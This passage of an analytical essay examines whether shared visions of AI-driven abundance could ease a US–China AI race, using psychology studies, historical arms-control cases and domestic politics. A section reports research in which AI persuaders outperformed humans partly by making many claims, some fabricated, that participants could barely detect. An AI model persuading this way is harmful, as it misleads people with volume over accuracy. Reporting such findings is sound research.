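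Across subjects, people were consistently more likely to support changes that they thought would make others warmer and more moral. Expected progress in technology or education did not consistently predict support. If people judge futures this way, a message about a thousandfold expansion would leave out what they care about most unless it also described how people would treat one another.

These results are correlations, however. Someone who already supports legal marijuana may imagine that it would make society kinder, without that belief having caused the support. In a larger study, with 6,196 participants in 24 countries, Bain and another team found that expectations of material progress were linked to support too. People were more willing to act on climate change if they thought doing so would bring economic and scientific development or create a more caring community. Each belief was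 linked to willingness to act about as strongly as the view that climate change is important. The pattern was similar among people who doubted that climate change was real, which is encouraging for Drexler, who wants to reach people who care about different things.

In *Functions of Utopia* (2018), Julian Fernando and colleagues tested the effect of imagining a future more directly. Participants who had thought about an ideal society were more inclined to criticise their own and said they were more willing to help change it. A further study suggested that this effect came from picturing the ideal first and then comparing the present with it. If so, a briefing that described only how rich everyone could become might be pleasant to read but easy to forget, and it would also need to show what the race was putting at risk.

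The participants imagined their own ideal societies, though, and nobody asked them to agree on one. An American general and a Chinese party official might both find the exercise inspiring but come away wanting different worlds. In a later paper, *Greens or Space Invaders* (2020), Fernando and colleagues also compared two popular kinds of utopia and found that a green one motivated people more than one full of advanced technology. Drexler's examples, such as energy on the scale of the solar system, sound much more like the second, though his milder example of very cheap solar power could fit either.

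All these studies mainly measured attitudes and intentions. People who say they will work for a better society often do nothing, and officials who like a vision still need an instruction, a budget and a superior's approval. The Brazilian tax letters are the best evidence here that changing officials' beliefs can change policy, but those officials learned about a specific action they could take when they returned home. Imagined futures may persuade people that a goal is worthwhile, but they do not give people a specific action to take.

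### AI as mediator and advocate

Drexler thinks AI could help with the persuasion itself. He suggests in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* that AI could help interest groups and nations recognise shared interests, and help negotiators understand mutually beneficial deals too complex for them to work out unaided.

An experiment in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024) gives this some support. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote down an opinion on a political question. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one it expected the group to support. The members criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

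The research involved 5,734 participants in Britain. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not experienced diplomats. The machine also relied on people to state their views honestly. Someone discussing British public policy in an online study has little reason to lie, but a government that reveals the minimum share it would accept can expect to be offered no more. Two rivals might both give a mediator false opinions, and it would then find common ground between positions that neither of them held.

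AI can also persuade people without acting as a neutral mediator. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in text conversations about British policy. The debaters chose the topics and had time to research them. They shifted participants' opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation, while the AI systems shifted them by about 13. In a separate test with real money, AI increased donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers increased them by about 7 pence.

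The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It made about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

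The effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. When donors made a new decision, about four and a half months after their conversation, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

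The Brazilian mayors, by contrast, still had more accurate beliefs after more than a year. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but the mayors had a practical use for what they had learned, as well as a printed summary and colleagues who could remind them. This is a point in favour of Drexler's contingency plans. By the next budget, an official may have forgotten what a persuasive chatbot said about abundance, but having to keep a plan up to date would bring them back to the idea.

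Persuasive AI would be equally useful to people who want to speed up the race. A system that can produce 37 claims in favor of sharing can produce as many in favor of dominance, and if officials are no better than the participants at spotting false claims, the side with more computing power could win the argument. Officials in Beijing would also have good reason to distrust an American system's arguments for cooperation, however persuasive they were.

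Drexler answers that no single system has to be trustworthy. He suggests using systems with different biases to explore the options and check one another's work. This could catch an error that only one system makes, or a claim that one government has slipped in to favour itself. It would be less useful against errors that the systems share because they learned from much the same books and websites, and forecasts of unprecedented growth could contain such errors. Drexler concedes that recognising shared interests "doesn't guarantee cooperative action". Participants in the Habermas Machine study could endorse a group statement without having to act on it, but a government that endorsed one about AI might then have to open its data centres.

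## Have shared ideas eased arms races before?

The Brazilian researchers followed their mayors for about two years at most. Drexler's idea would have to pass from experts to their own government and then to a rival's, which could take decades. The closest evidence therefore comes from history. People tried at least four times in the twentieth century to make great powers less dangerous to one another by changing what they believed. Norman Angell, an English journalist, argued before the First World War that conquest didn't pay. Dwight Eisenhower offered the world peaceful atomic energy in 1953. American strategists spent much of the 1960s trying to convince the Soviet Union that missile defences were dangerous. In the 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev took up ideas about mutual security that experts in both blocs had discussed for years.

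The first two attempts did not slow the arms races of their day. Agreements to limit weapons came after the other two, but so many other things were changing that historians still argue about how much the ideas contributed.

### Angell and the profits of conquest

Angell, who managed the Paris edition of the Daily Mail, first made his case in a 1909 pamphlet and expanded it into a book, *The Great Illusion*, the following year. He disputed the assumption, held by many Europeans at the time, that a country could grow rich by taking its neighbours' territory and trade. He argued that a modern conqueror can't carry off much of value, because the wealth of an industrial country depends on credit and contracts. If a German army emptied the vaults of the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German merchants and banks that did business with London. If the army left private property alone, the inhabitants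 would keep it and ordinary Germans would be no richer.

He also pointed to the bond market, where Belgium's 3% bonds traded at 96 and Germany's at 82. Investors evidently didn't think wealth needed a large army to protect it. But the great powers had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, so its safety depended on other countries' armies, and Germany invaded it in 1914.

Angell did not predict that war had become impossible, though people have often mocked him for it. When war broke out in the Balkans in 1912, Winston Churchill made fun of those who had called the danger of war an illusion. Angell (1912) quoted the taunt at the front of *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* and answered that the illusion was the belief that war brought benefits. He thought war quite likely for as long as people held that belief. He understood that persuading one side wouldn't be enough, and wrote in *The Great Illusion*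 that he would not cut Britain's military budget by a single pound while Europe's political ideas stayed as they were.

Angell spread his idea among Britain's elite with unusual success. The pamphlet attracted no public attention at first, according to a review that he reprinted in *The Fruits of Victory*. Its book version went on to sell around two million copies, by the usual estimate, and was translated into more than 20 languages. Viscount Esher, who sat on the committee that planned Britain's defence, lectured on it at Cambridge and the Sorbonne. In 1912 the industrialist Richard Garton paid for a foundation to promote Angell's ideas, and its trustees included Esher and a former prime minister, Arthur Balfour.

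Angell's ideas had much less influence on the people who took Germany and Austria-Hungary to war. Germany's most senior general, Helmuth von Moltke, had told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came, the better. Esher made the same mistake that people made about the cartoon security guards, but with far worse consequences. The historian Barbara Tuchman records in *The Guns of August* (1962) that he believed Germany was as receptive to Angell's doctrine as Britain.

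Even if Moltke had accepted the argument, he might still have wanted war. The German generals feared that Russia would be too strong to fight once it finished expanding its army, which they expected by about 1917. Austria-Hungary's leaders feared that Serbian nationalism would break up the empire. Neither government was mainly hoping for profit, so proof that war would be unprofitable gave them little reason to stop. Drexler makes the same distinction when he says that abundance addresses motivation and not security.

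British ministers took the economic damage seriously, but it didn't keep them out of the war. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Parliament on 3 August 1914 that Britain would suffer little more by fighting than by standing aside. He reasoned that Britain traded with everyone, so a European war would hurt it either way. Angell had emphasised how closely the powers' economies were connected, but Grey drew the opposite conclusion from this.

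Angell's central claim may also be wrong. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman found that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial economies of occupied Western Europe, because frightened people kept working. Conquest could therefore be profitable, but only if the conqueror was ruthless.

### Eisenhower's offer of atomic abundance

Eisenhower's proposal resembles Drexler's more closely, because it promised rivals a new source of wealth. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower (1953) first described the nuclear danger. The United States had carried out 42 nuclear tests since 1945, and the Soviet Union now had the bomb too. He then suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear materials to a new international agency, which would distribute them for use in medicine,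 farming and electricity generation, especially in countries short of power. He said danger and hope should both be "shared by all". He wanted the powers to start with small contributions, because these would not require the elaborate inspections that had defeated earlier plans.

Soviet leaders had good reasons to suspect the offer. The president's adviser on psychological warfare, C. D. Jackson, wrote the early drafts of the speech, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. American information agencies promoted the speech around the world as proof that the United States wanted peace. Less than six weeks before the speech, Eisenhower had approved a secret policy that made nuclear weapons as available for use as any other munitions. Two days after it, he wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still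 improve its relative position. Soviet leaders could have believed everything he said about the benefits of atomic energy and still refused, because equal contributions would have taken a larger share of their smaller stockpile.

Soviet leaders shared Eisenhower's enthusiasm for atomic energy. In June 1954 the Soviet Union connected a small nuclear reactor to its electricity grid, and the next year Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva and published reactor research they had kept secret. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the International Atomic Energy Agency when it opened in 1957. Each wanted atomic energy and knew that the other did too, which is more agreement about future gains than the United States and China have reached on AI.

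Yet the arms race accelerated. Between 1953 and 1960, the American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads to about 18,600, and the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 120 to 1,600. Nuclear power stations did not protect either country from a surprise attack, and both governments could build reactors and bombs at the same time.

The proposal also helped spread the means of making weapons. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, in 1954 that power reactors would produce material for bombs. Dulles had not understood this, and one of his advisers had to tell him Molotov was right. The new agency received very little material to distribute, so the United States made separate deals with dozens of countries, trained their scientists and sold them research reactors. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that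 Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

Researchers disagree about how often civilian nuclear help led to weapons programmes. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received such help were more likely to begin weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to get the bomb, partly because such programmes attract inspectors and expose a country to sanctions. Both could be right if nuclear help makes a weapons programme more tempting but also easier to detect and punish.

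Peaceful atomic energy was more useful to arms control as part of a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the treaty because they feared a world with many nuclear powers. The offer of technology made it easier for other countries to sign, but it came with conditions that inspectors could check, and the two rivals agreed to the treaty without giving up any of their own weapons.

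Nuclear power produced less abundance than promised. In 1954 the chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power now supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, and utilities still charge for it by the unit. If the superpowers had made a security bargain that depended on Strauss's forecast, they would have had a reason to reopen it within twenty years.

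### How arms control reached Moscow

By the late 1950s, some American experts had turned from seeking a way to win a nuclear war to asking how both sides could avoid one. In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) treats them as an epistemic community, a network of specialists with recognised expertise who agree about how the world works, what is worth wanting, how to judge evidence and which policy to promote. In his *Introduction* to the same journal issue, Peter Haas explains that such experts matter most when leaders face uncertain, technical problems. Leaders then turn to specialists, whose description of a problem can affect what the leaders think their country's interests are.

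The strategists' most surprising conclusion was that defending cities against missiles could make war more likely. Suppose one country can destroy most of its rival's missiles in a surprise attack and shoot down the few that survive. Fearing such an attack, the rival will build more missiles or prepare to fire sooner. If both countries leave their cities exposed, neither can gain by striking first. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who later advised President Kennedy, came to a related view after directing the staff of a 1957 government study of civil defence. He concluded that if the Soviet Union kept matching American efforts, the United States could not prevent enormous loss of life in a nuclear war, however much it spent on defence.

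In Adler's account, the experts developed the idea, the American government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, it spread to the Soviet Union, and the two countries wrote it into a treaty in 1972. He also finds that the experts were several factions united against common opponents. This is mildly encouraging for Drexler's strategy, because it suggests that his analysts wouldn't all have to agree about AI.

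Soviet scientists heard the argument against missile defence at the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from East and West that began in 1957. Two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented it at a 1964 meeting in India, but the Soviet participants were mostly unconvinced. Western experts seem to have expected quicker success. Adler quotes another scholar's remark that Westerners at East–West talks in the 1950s often expected to win over the other side "by logical argument".

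Officials in Washington also disagreed. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued that the Soviet Union would build enough extra missiles to overwhelm any American defense, so the United States would spend billions and be no safer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that saving some lives would justify the cost, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. President Johnson met both sides on 4 January 1967. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists Wiesner and several other scientists among those present, so the experts had the access to a leader that Drexler's plan requires. Johnson held off on full deployment while he found out whether the Soviet Union would accept limits.

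Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, heard the case a few weeks later in London from Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, and his foreign secretary, George Brown. An American official copied parts of the British record into the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). Kosygin said he "fully understood" that defences on one side would stimulate new offensive weapons on the other, but he rejected the conclusion. Missile defences protected people, he said, and if every country had perfect ones, nobody would need to fear nuclear war. He called the American position "obscurantism and misanthropy" because it seemed to concern killing people as cheaply as possible. He also predicted that the powers would spend the money they saved on defences on offensive weapons.

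In June 1967 Johnson and Kosygin met in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara made his case for limiting defences over lunch, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Benjamin Read summarised the exchange in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Kosygin complained that the Americans wanted to limit defences and leave offensive weapons alone. McNamara and Johnson both told him they meant to limit offensive weapons too, but two days later he was still objecting that their proposals were too narrow. He also wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East before discussing arms.

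The setting may have made matters worse. That August, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, described a conversation with his Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Dobrynin, in a letter now in the National Security Archive. Dobrynin thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin privately, since a large audience had inhibited him and a private talk with Dobrynin had been much more convincing. Lunch had also ended before McNamara finished. This complicates the case for public announcements, because an audience can make leaders less willing to explore an argument or admit that it has persuaded them.

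### From Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

The Soviet position changed over the next two and a half years. In June 1968 Kosygin agreed to talks on both offensive and defensive weapons, though the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them. When the talks began in Helsinki in November 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, called missile defences destabilising. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the two powers limited themselves to two defensive sites each and agreed not to build a nationwide defence.

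Adler attributes much of this to the spread of American ideas, and Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), stresses the role of Soviet scientists who had heard those ideas from Western colleagues. But the Soviet government had other reasons to change its mind. William Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, cites a CIA report that the Soviet Union had scaled back Moscow's defences, probably because it realised that a determined attack could overwhelm them. It also had less to fear from a freeze because its supply of land-based missiles had tripled in little more than two years, as Time's *The ABM* reported. With a poor defensive system and a growing offensive force, the Soviet government could have favoured a ban on defences even without the influence of American ideas.

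American leaders did not fully accept the theory either. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told Nixon that banning missile defences was "probably not in our interest". A ban would make it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike, and he worried that this could weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. The strategists wanted a ban because it would leave both sides able to retaliate.

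Nixon and Kissinger supported missile defence partly as something to bargain with, but Congress was reluctant to pay for it. In August 1969 the system survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. The *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), prepared to help officials defend the agreements, stated bluntly that the United States could not race the Soviet Union in numbers of offensive missiles until 1978, and that a race in defences might not win political support at home.

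Neither side seems to have understood how far the other had moved. Even after Semenov's remarks in Helsinki, Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviet Union most likely wanted a limited defence against countries such as China. In April 1970 the Americans proposed limiting missile defence to the two capitals. Burr suspects they expected a refusal that would help them get more money from Congress. When the Soviet delegation responded positively, American officials worried that Congress would find out. Each government had its own reasons to sign, so they reached an agreement without the common knowledge that theorists recommend.

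But the strategists' idea did shape the agreement. Two governments that only wanted to save money could have limited missiles, bombers or budgets. They would have had little reason to forbid each other to defend their own cities, a ban Kosygin had considered perverse in 1967. By June 1972 Kissinger was giving Congress the strategists' argument for the treaty, that limits on defence reduced the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

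Kosygin was partly right about the money. The two countries also agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, but they did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and they added thousands of warheads over the following decade. The treaty probably prevented an even larger build-up, though nobody can measure how large it would have been.

### Gorbachev and the new thinking

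Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and soon began to speak of "new thinking" in foreign policy. He argued that the Soviet Union could not make itself secure by making the United States insecure, and that survival mattered more than class struggle. He also wanted armed forces sufficient for defence but unable to launch a large attack, an aim very close to the defensive stability that Drexler recommends.

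Experts had developed these ideas before Gorbachev took office. The Palme Commission, an international group led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, published *Common Security* in 1982. Its members included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, who ran Moscow's main institute for the study of the United States and later advised Gorbachev. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in *Ideas Do Not Float Freely* (1994) that such ideas reached Moscow through networks linking Western peace researchers, West German Social Democrats, American arms-control specialists and Soviet institutes. The ideas' influence depended on each country's political system. Experts found it hard to reach the top of the Soviet government, but a leader they persuaded could change policy quickly. American specialists could get a hearing much more easily in Washington but had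 less effect on policy.

Evangelista gives concrete examples. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, as foreign doctors and scientists had urged him to, and kept the ban for about 18 months while the United States continued testing. In 1986 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov helped an American environmental group install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. The sensors showed that outsiders could monitor a test ban from inside the country, an arrangement Soviet negotiators had resisted for decades. Soviet scientists also argued that their country could counter Reagan's planned missile shield cheaply, without copying it. In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on the shield as a condition for removing medium-range missiles, and that December he and Reagan signed a treaty to abolish them.

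Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth made the strongest case against this account in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000/01). The Soviet economy had been slowing for years and was much smaller than America's, yet the government spent perhaps 15% or more of national output on defence. Western companies were also spreading research and production across many countries, which raised the economic cost of staying isolated. Brooks and Wohlforth cite interviews and memoirs in which conservative officials and generals accepted the need for retreat, though they disliked the new ideas. If people who rejected those ideas supported similar policies, economic decline may explain both the policies and the popularity of the ideas that justified them.

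In a reply published in 2002, Robert English, a historian of Soviet intellectual life, objected that decline did not determine how Soviet leaders would respond to it. Yuri Andropov, who led the country from 1982 to 1984, faced much the same problems and responded with discipline campaigns at home and continued confrontation abroad. Gorbachev's rivals for the leadership might have done the same. English had also traced the new thinking to the 1950s and 1960s, when a generation of Soviet specialists began to travel and read foreign work and came to see their country as part of a wider civilisation. Because the crisis came later, those specialists could not have been rationalising it. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that they had never claimed that decline determined every choice, and that the question was how much each cause contributed.

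The timing suggests that neither economic decline nor new ideas would have changed Soviet policy alone. In the 1970s, Arbatov's institute was already advising Soviet leaders and the economy was already slowing, but the government kept expanding its forces. Policy changed when economic trouble became harder to ignore and a leader who liked the new ideas took power. This fits Legro's view that an old idea gives way only when it has visibly failed and a replacement is ready. Brooks and Wohlforth could fairly respond that the decline became much worse in the 1980s, particularly after oil prices collapsed in 1986, so it might explain the timing alone. However, a poor country can keep preparing for war if its rulers insist, as North Korea does.

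At their first summit in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev made the declaration about nuclear war that the five main nuclear powers repeated in 2022, but many American officials continued to suspect that Gorbachev only wanted a rest before competing again. He reassured them mainly through concessions. Under the 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors watch. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million men. President Bush still ordered a lengthy review of American policy toward the Soviet Union when he took office the following month. Each Soviet concession would have weakened a government that was secretly planning an attack, so it was better evidence of Soviet intentions than any declaration could be.

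Networks of American and Russian nuclear security experts lasted longer than the cooperation they did much to start. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of scientists from the two countries who worked together in the 1990s, finds that many joint programmes eventually faltered. Other researchers have usually blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

### Gains or danger?

| Case | Belief, and who spread it | Did both sides hold it and know it? | Other pressures | What followed |
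|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Illusion* | Conquest brings no profit (Angell and British patrons) | Widely discussed in Britain, with little effect on German generals; Esher misjudged this | Fear of Russia's growth, alliances, nationalism | War in 1914 |
| Atoms for Peace | Atomic energy can benefit everyone (Eisenhower and American publicity) | Both wanted the energy, but Moscow distrusted the offer | Rapidly growing arsenals | A new agency, wider access to reactors, a faster arms race |
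| Missile defence | Defending cities feeds the race (American strategists and Pugwash scientists) | Moscow had moved by 1969; Washington was slow to notice and only partly agreed | Cost, weak technology, a reluctant Congress | ABM Treaty in 1972, then many more warheads |
| New thinking | Neither side can be secure alone (Soviet institutes and Western experts) | Gorbachev held it first; his concessions persuaded Washington | Soviet economic decline | Missile treaty, troop cuts, the end of the Cold War |

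In the two cases that produced limits on weapons, the experts mainly taught governments about the dangers of the security dilemma. Both superpowers also hoped to save money. Gorbachev expected peace to help him rebuild the Soviet economy, but he hoped to gain by easing a burden at home, not by sharing a vast new source of wealth with Reagan. The two appeals that relied most on promised gains, Angell's and Eisenhower's, did not restrain the rivals' military plans.

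Whether fear or hope seems to work better may depend on which cases we choose. In 1946, a year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the danger of atomic weapons, the United States proposed placing atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1951, France and West Germany joined four neighbours in pooling their coal and steel industries, partly because they expected to share the economic gains. They have not fought one another since. Drexler could cite this as a success, although West Germany was then a defeated country under partial occupation, and American troops were protecting both countries from the Soviet Union. France no longer had to fear an independent German army, which made it much easier to focus on economic gains. An AI agreement reached after both powers felt secure might resemble the coal and steel community, but Drexler wants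 the prospect of gains to help produce that security.

The ideas did more to shape how governments responded to existing pressures than to create new ones. The cost of missile defence would have troubled both superpowers anyway, and arms-control theory gave them a reason to limit defences in particular. Soviet decline made some change of policy attractive, and the new thinking made accommodation look better than isolation or repression. Before 1914, the strongest pressures pushed the German generals towards an early war, and nobody had given them a peaceful way to respond to Russia's growth. An idea about AI would therefore have its best chance if both governments already wanted relief from a pressure such as the cost of the race or the fear of an accident.

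Four cases can't establish any of this firmly, because there are more possible explanations than outcomes and several causes changed together in each case. Scholars also tend to study ideas that became famous, so the record contains few of the many plans that reached ministers and had no effect. Counting those plans would probably lower the apparent success rate. The Cold War cases are also hardly independent tests, since they involved the same two superpowers, the same weapons and some of the same scientists.

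An AI race could also move faster than the nuclear one did. Fifteen years passed between Wiesner's civil-defence study and the ABM Treaty, and five between the Palme Commission's report and the missile treaty of 1987. In those years, leaders retired, weapons failed their tests and each government watched whether the other kept its promises. The scenario in Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* could leave rival governments only months to change course.

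## Can changed beliefs overcome security institutions and domestic politics?

A US president who came to believe in abundance would still have a defence department that prepares for war with China, a Congress that distrusts China and companies that profit from developing AI faster. Xi Jinping has no elections to win, but he relies on an army and security services that have their own reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. The most serious doubt about Drexler's strategy is that these pressures influence governments more than any leader's picture of the future does. If so, persuading both leaders in time could still change very little.

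### Planning for what a rival could do

In January 1907 Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk at the British Foreign Office, wrote a memorandum about Germany. He couldn't tell whether its leaders had a plan to dominate Europe or were drifting without one. He concluded that a Germany strong enough to dominate would be just as dangerous either way.

Defence planners still reason like this, because weapons take years to build and a government's intentions can change overnight. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump has about two years left in office, and a Chinese planner has to prepare for whoever follows him. If each new American president had a 90% chance of accepting the case for sharing, the chance that three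 in a row would accept it would be 73%, slightly less than the confidence that cooperation required in the earlier example based on Drexler's scores.

AI is especially awkward for such planners because the same chips can be used to design medicines or to look for weaknesses in a power grid. American export controls limit what China could do with these chips, so the controls would appeal even to an official who thought Xi entirely sincere. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States was not trying to strangle China but did insist on a favourable balance of power in the region. A Chinese general could believe Colby's assurance and still have to plan for a balance of power that was unfavourable to China.

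Drexler accepts that good intentions are not enough, so he also wants to change the weapons. *Coercive Cooperation* draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 argument that the security dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler expects AI to bring about both conditions. His example of AI-enabled defence is a system that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and intervenes to stop anyone from making a pandemic organism. But a system that can see into every laboratory and intervene there would hardly look defensive to a country that didn't control it. Drexler acknowledges that intervention at this level suggests "dystopian prospects", and he relies on limits to what inspectors can see to make it tolerable. Until such a system exists and both sides trust it, planners will keep preparing for what the rival could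 do.

### Agencies with missions of their own

Governments also do things that no leader would have chosen. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, attributes some of these to organisations following their routines. The Soviet Union tried to put missiles in Cuba secretly, but its crews laid out the sites much as they did at home and at first left them uncamouflaged, so American analysts could recognise them in aerial photographs. Allison attributes other decisions to bargaining among officials, whose positions often depend on which department they run.

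Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, described how political bargaining could override even a persuasive argument. In September 1967, a few months after lecturing Kosygin on the dangers of missile defence, McNamara repeated the case in a speech and then announced that the United States would build a small missile defence system against China. According to Halperin, President Johnson wanted to avoid a fight with his generals and their Senate allies before an election year.

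The Trump administration has been divided over AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured selling American chips to China, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has taken a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Commerce looks after exporters, so Allison's theory fits Lutnick quite well. It would not have predicted the position of Bessent, who has led the AI talks with China while his department helped to draft new limits on China's access to chips. The American and Chinese militaries have also been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but The Korea Times reports that differing views within the American administration have slowed it.

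Military programmes have continued alongside the diplomacy. On 30 September, less than a week after the White House announced an AI dialogue with China, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Once a command exists, its officers' careers will depend on it, and the prospect of economic growth is unlikely to persuade them to recommend closing it.

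Such disputes are harder to observe in China, but some of its agencies have visible reasons to resist a bargain. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army wants AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. An agreement that put more people into those decisions would reduce that advantage. China's internet regulator requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and foreign inspectors in a data centre might learn how the party censors and watches citizens.

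Self-reliance also has supporters in China. In July 2025 China's regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip company, over supposed security risks in a chip that the US government had just agreed to let it sell. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips while China built up its own industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American hawks who want to cut China off and Chinese officials who want to stop depending on America both favor less chip trade between the two countries. If an American president offered to relax the controls, China might no longer want the chips very much.

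Drexler answers that defence contractors, intelligence agencies and military laboratories would gain larger roles designing and building defensive systems, and that much of what they had already developed for the arms race would remain useful. This is probably his best reply, because no one would have to give up a budget. It works better for contractors, which can sell whatever the government orders, than for armed services. Halperin found that a service fights hardest for the work its leading officers consider its essence. For the American air force, that meant flying combat aircraft, and many of its officers were slow to welcome missiles even though missiles brought it money. New defensive work might also go to a different agency from the one that lost its old mission.

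### What a leader can get approved at home

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game played on two boards. A leader has to reach a deal with foreign counterparts and also get it accepted at home. Each country has what Putnam called a "win-set", the range of deals that could win domestic approval, and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

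Suppose Congress insisted that any AI agreement give the United States at least 60% of the new wealth, and China's leadership insisted on at least 45% for China. No division would satisfy both, even if a thousandfold expansion would make each country hundreds of times richer on either side's terms. Abundance helps only if the people who can block a deal care about how much their country gets, not just whether it gets more than its rival. An American treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could stop one. A president can bypass the Senate with a less formal agreement, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

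Elizabeth Saunders argues in *The Insiders' Game* (2024) that even in a democracy, decisions about war and peace depend heavily on a fairly small number of legislators, military leaders and senior officials. They can make a policy politically harder for a president by criticising it or withholding their help, and he can win their support with concessions on other issues. If she is right, Drexler's advisers could do more by persuading a few respected generals and committee chairs than by campaigning among voters. But these insiders currently seem to be moving toward tougher restrictions on China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that lawmakers were close to a deal to ban Chinese cars, and that William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected Democrats in the new Congress to press for tougher chip controls.

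Interest groups can also combine their demands into a policy more dangerous than any of them wanted. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder described how this happened in Germany before the First World War. Heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, and landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. The army wanted to be ready for a quick offensive. The groups supported one another's demands, which left Germany with more enemies than it could handle, and they justified the combined policy by claiming that Germany could be safe only through expansion.

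A similar coalition could form around AI in American politics. Security officials want export controls, AI companies want fewer rules and faster building permits, and the armed forces want autonomous weapons. Each can claim that beating China requires what it already wanted. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It promised to oppose policies that would help China overtake the United States in AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours stronger safeguards but also supports controls on chip exports. A candidate who wanted to share AI's gains with China would have no obvious funder on either side.

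Not every domestic pressure speeds up the race. Nvidia, which has lobbied for years to keep selling to China, has a commercial interest in calmer relations. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties showed opposition to unlimited data-centre construction in the 2026 midterm elections. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But these groups want very different things, and few are asking for a bargain with China.

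### Why hawks can make peace more cheaply

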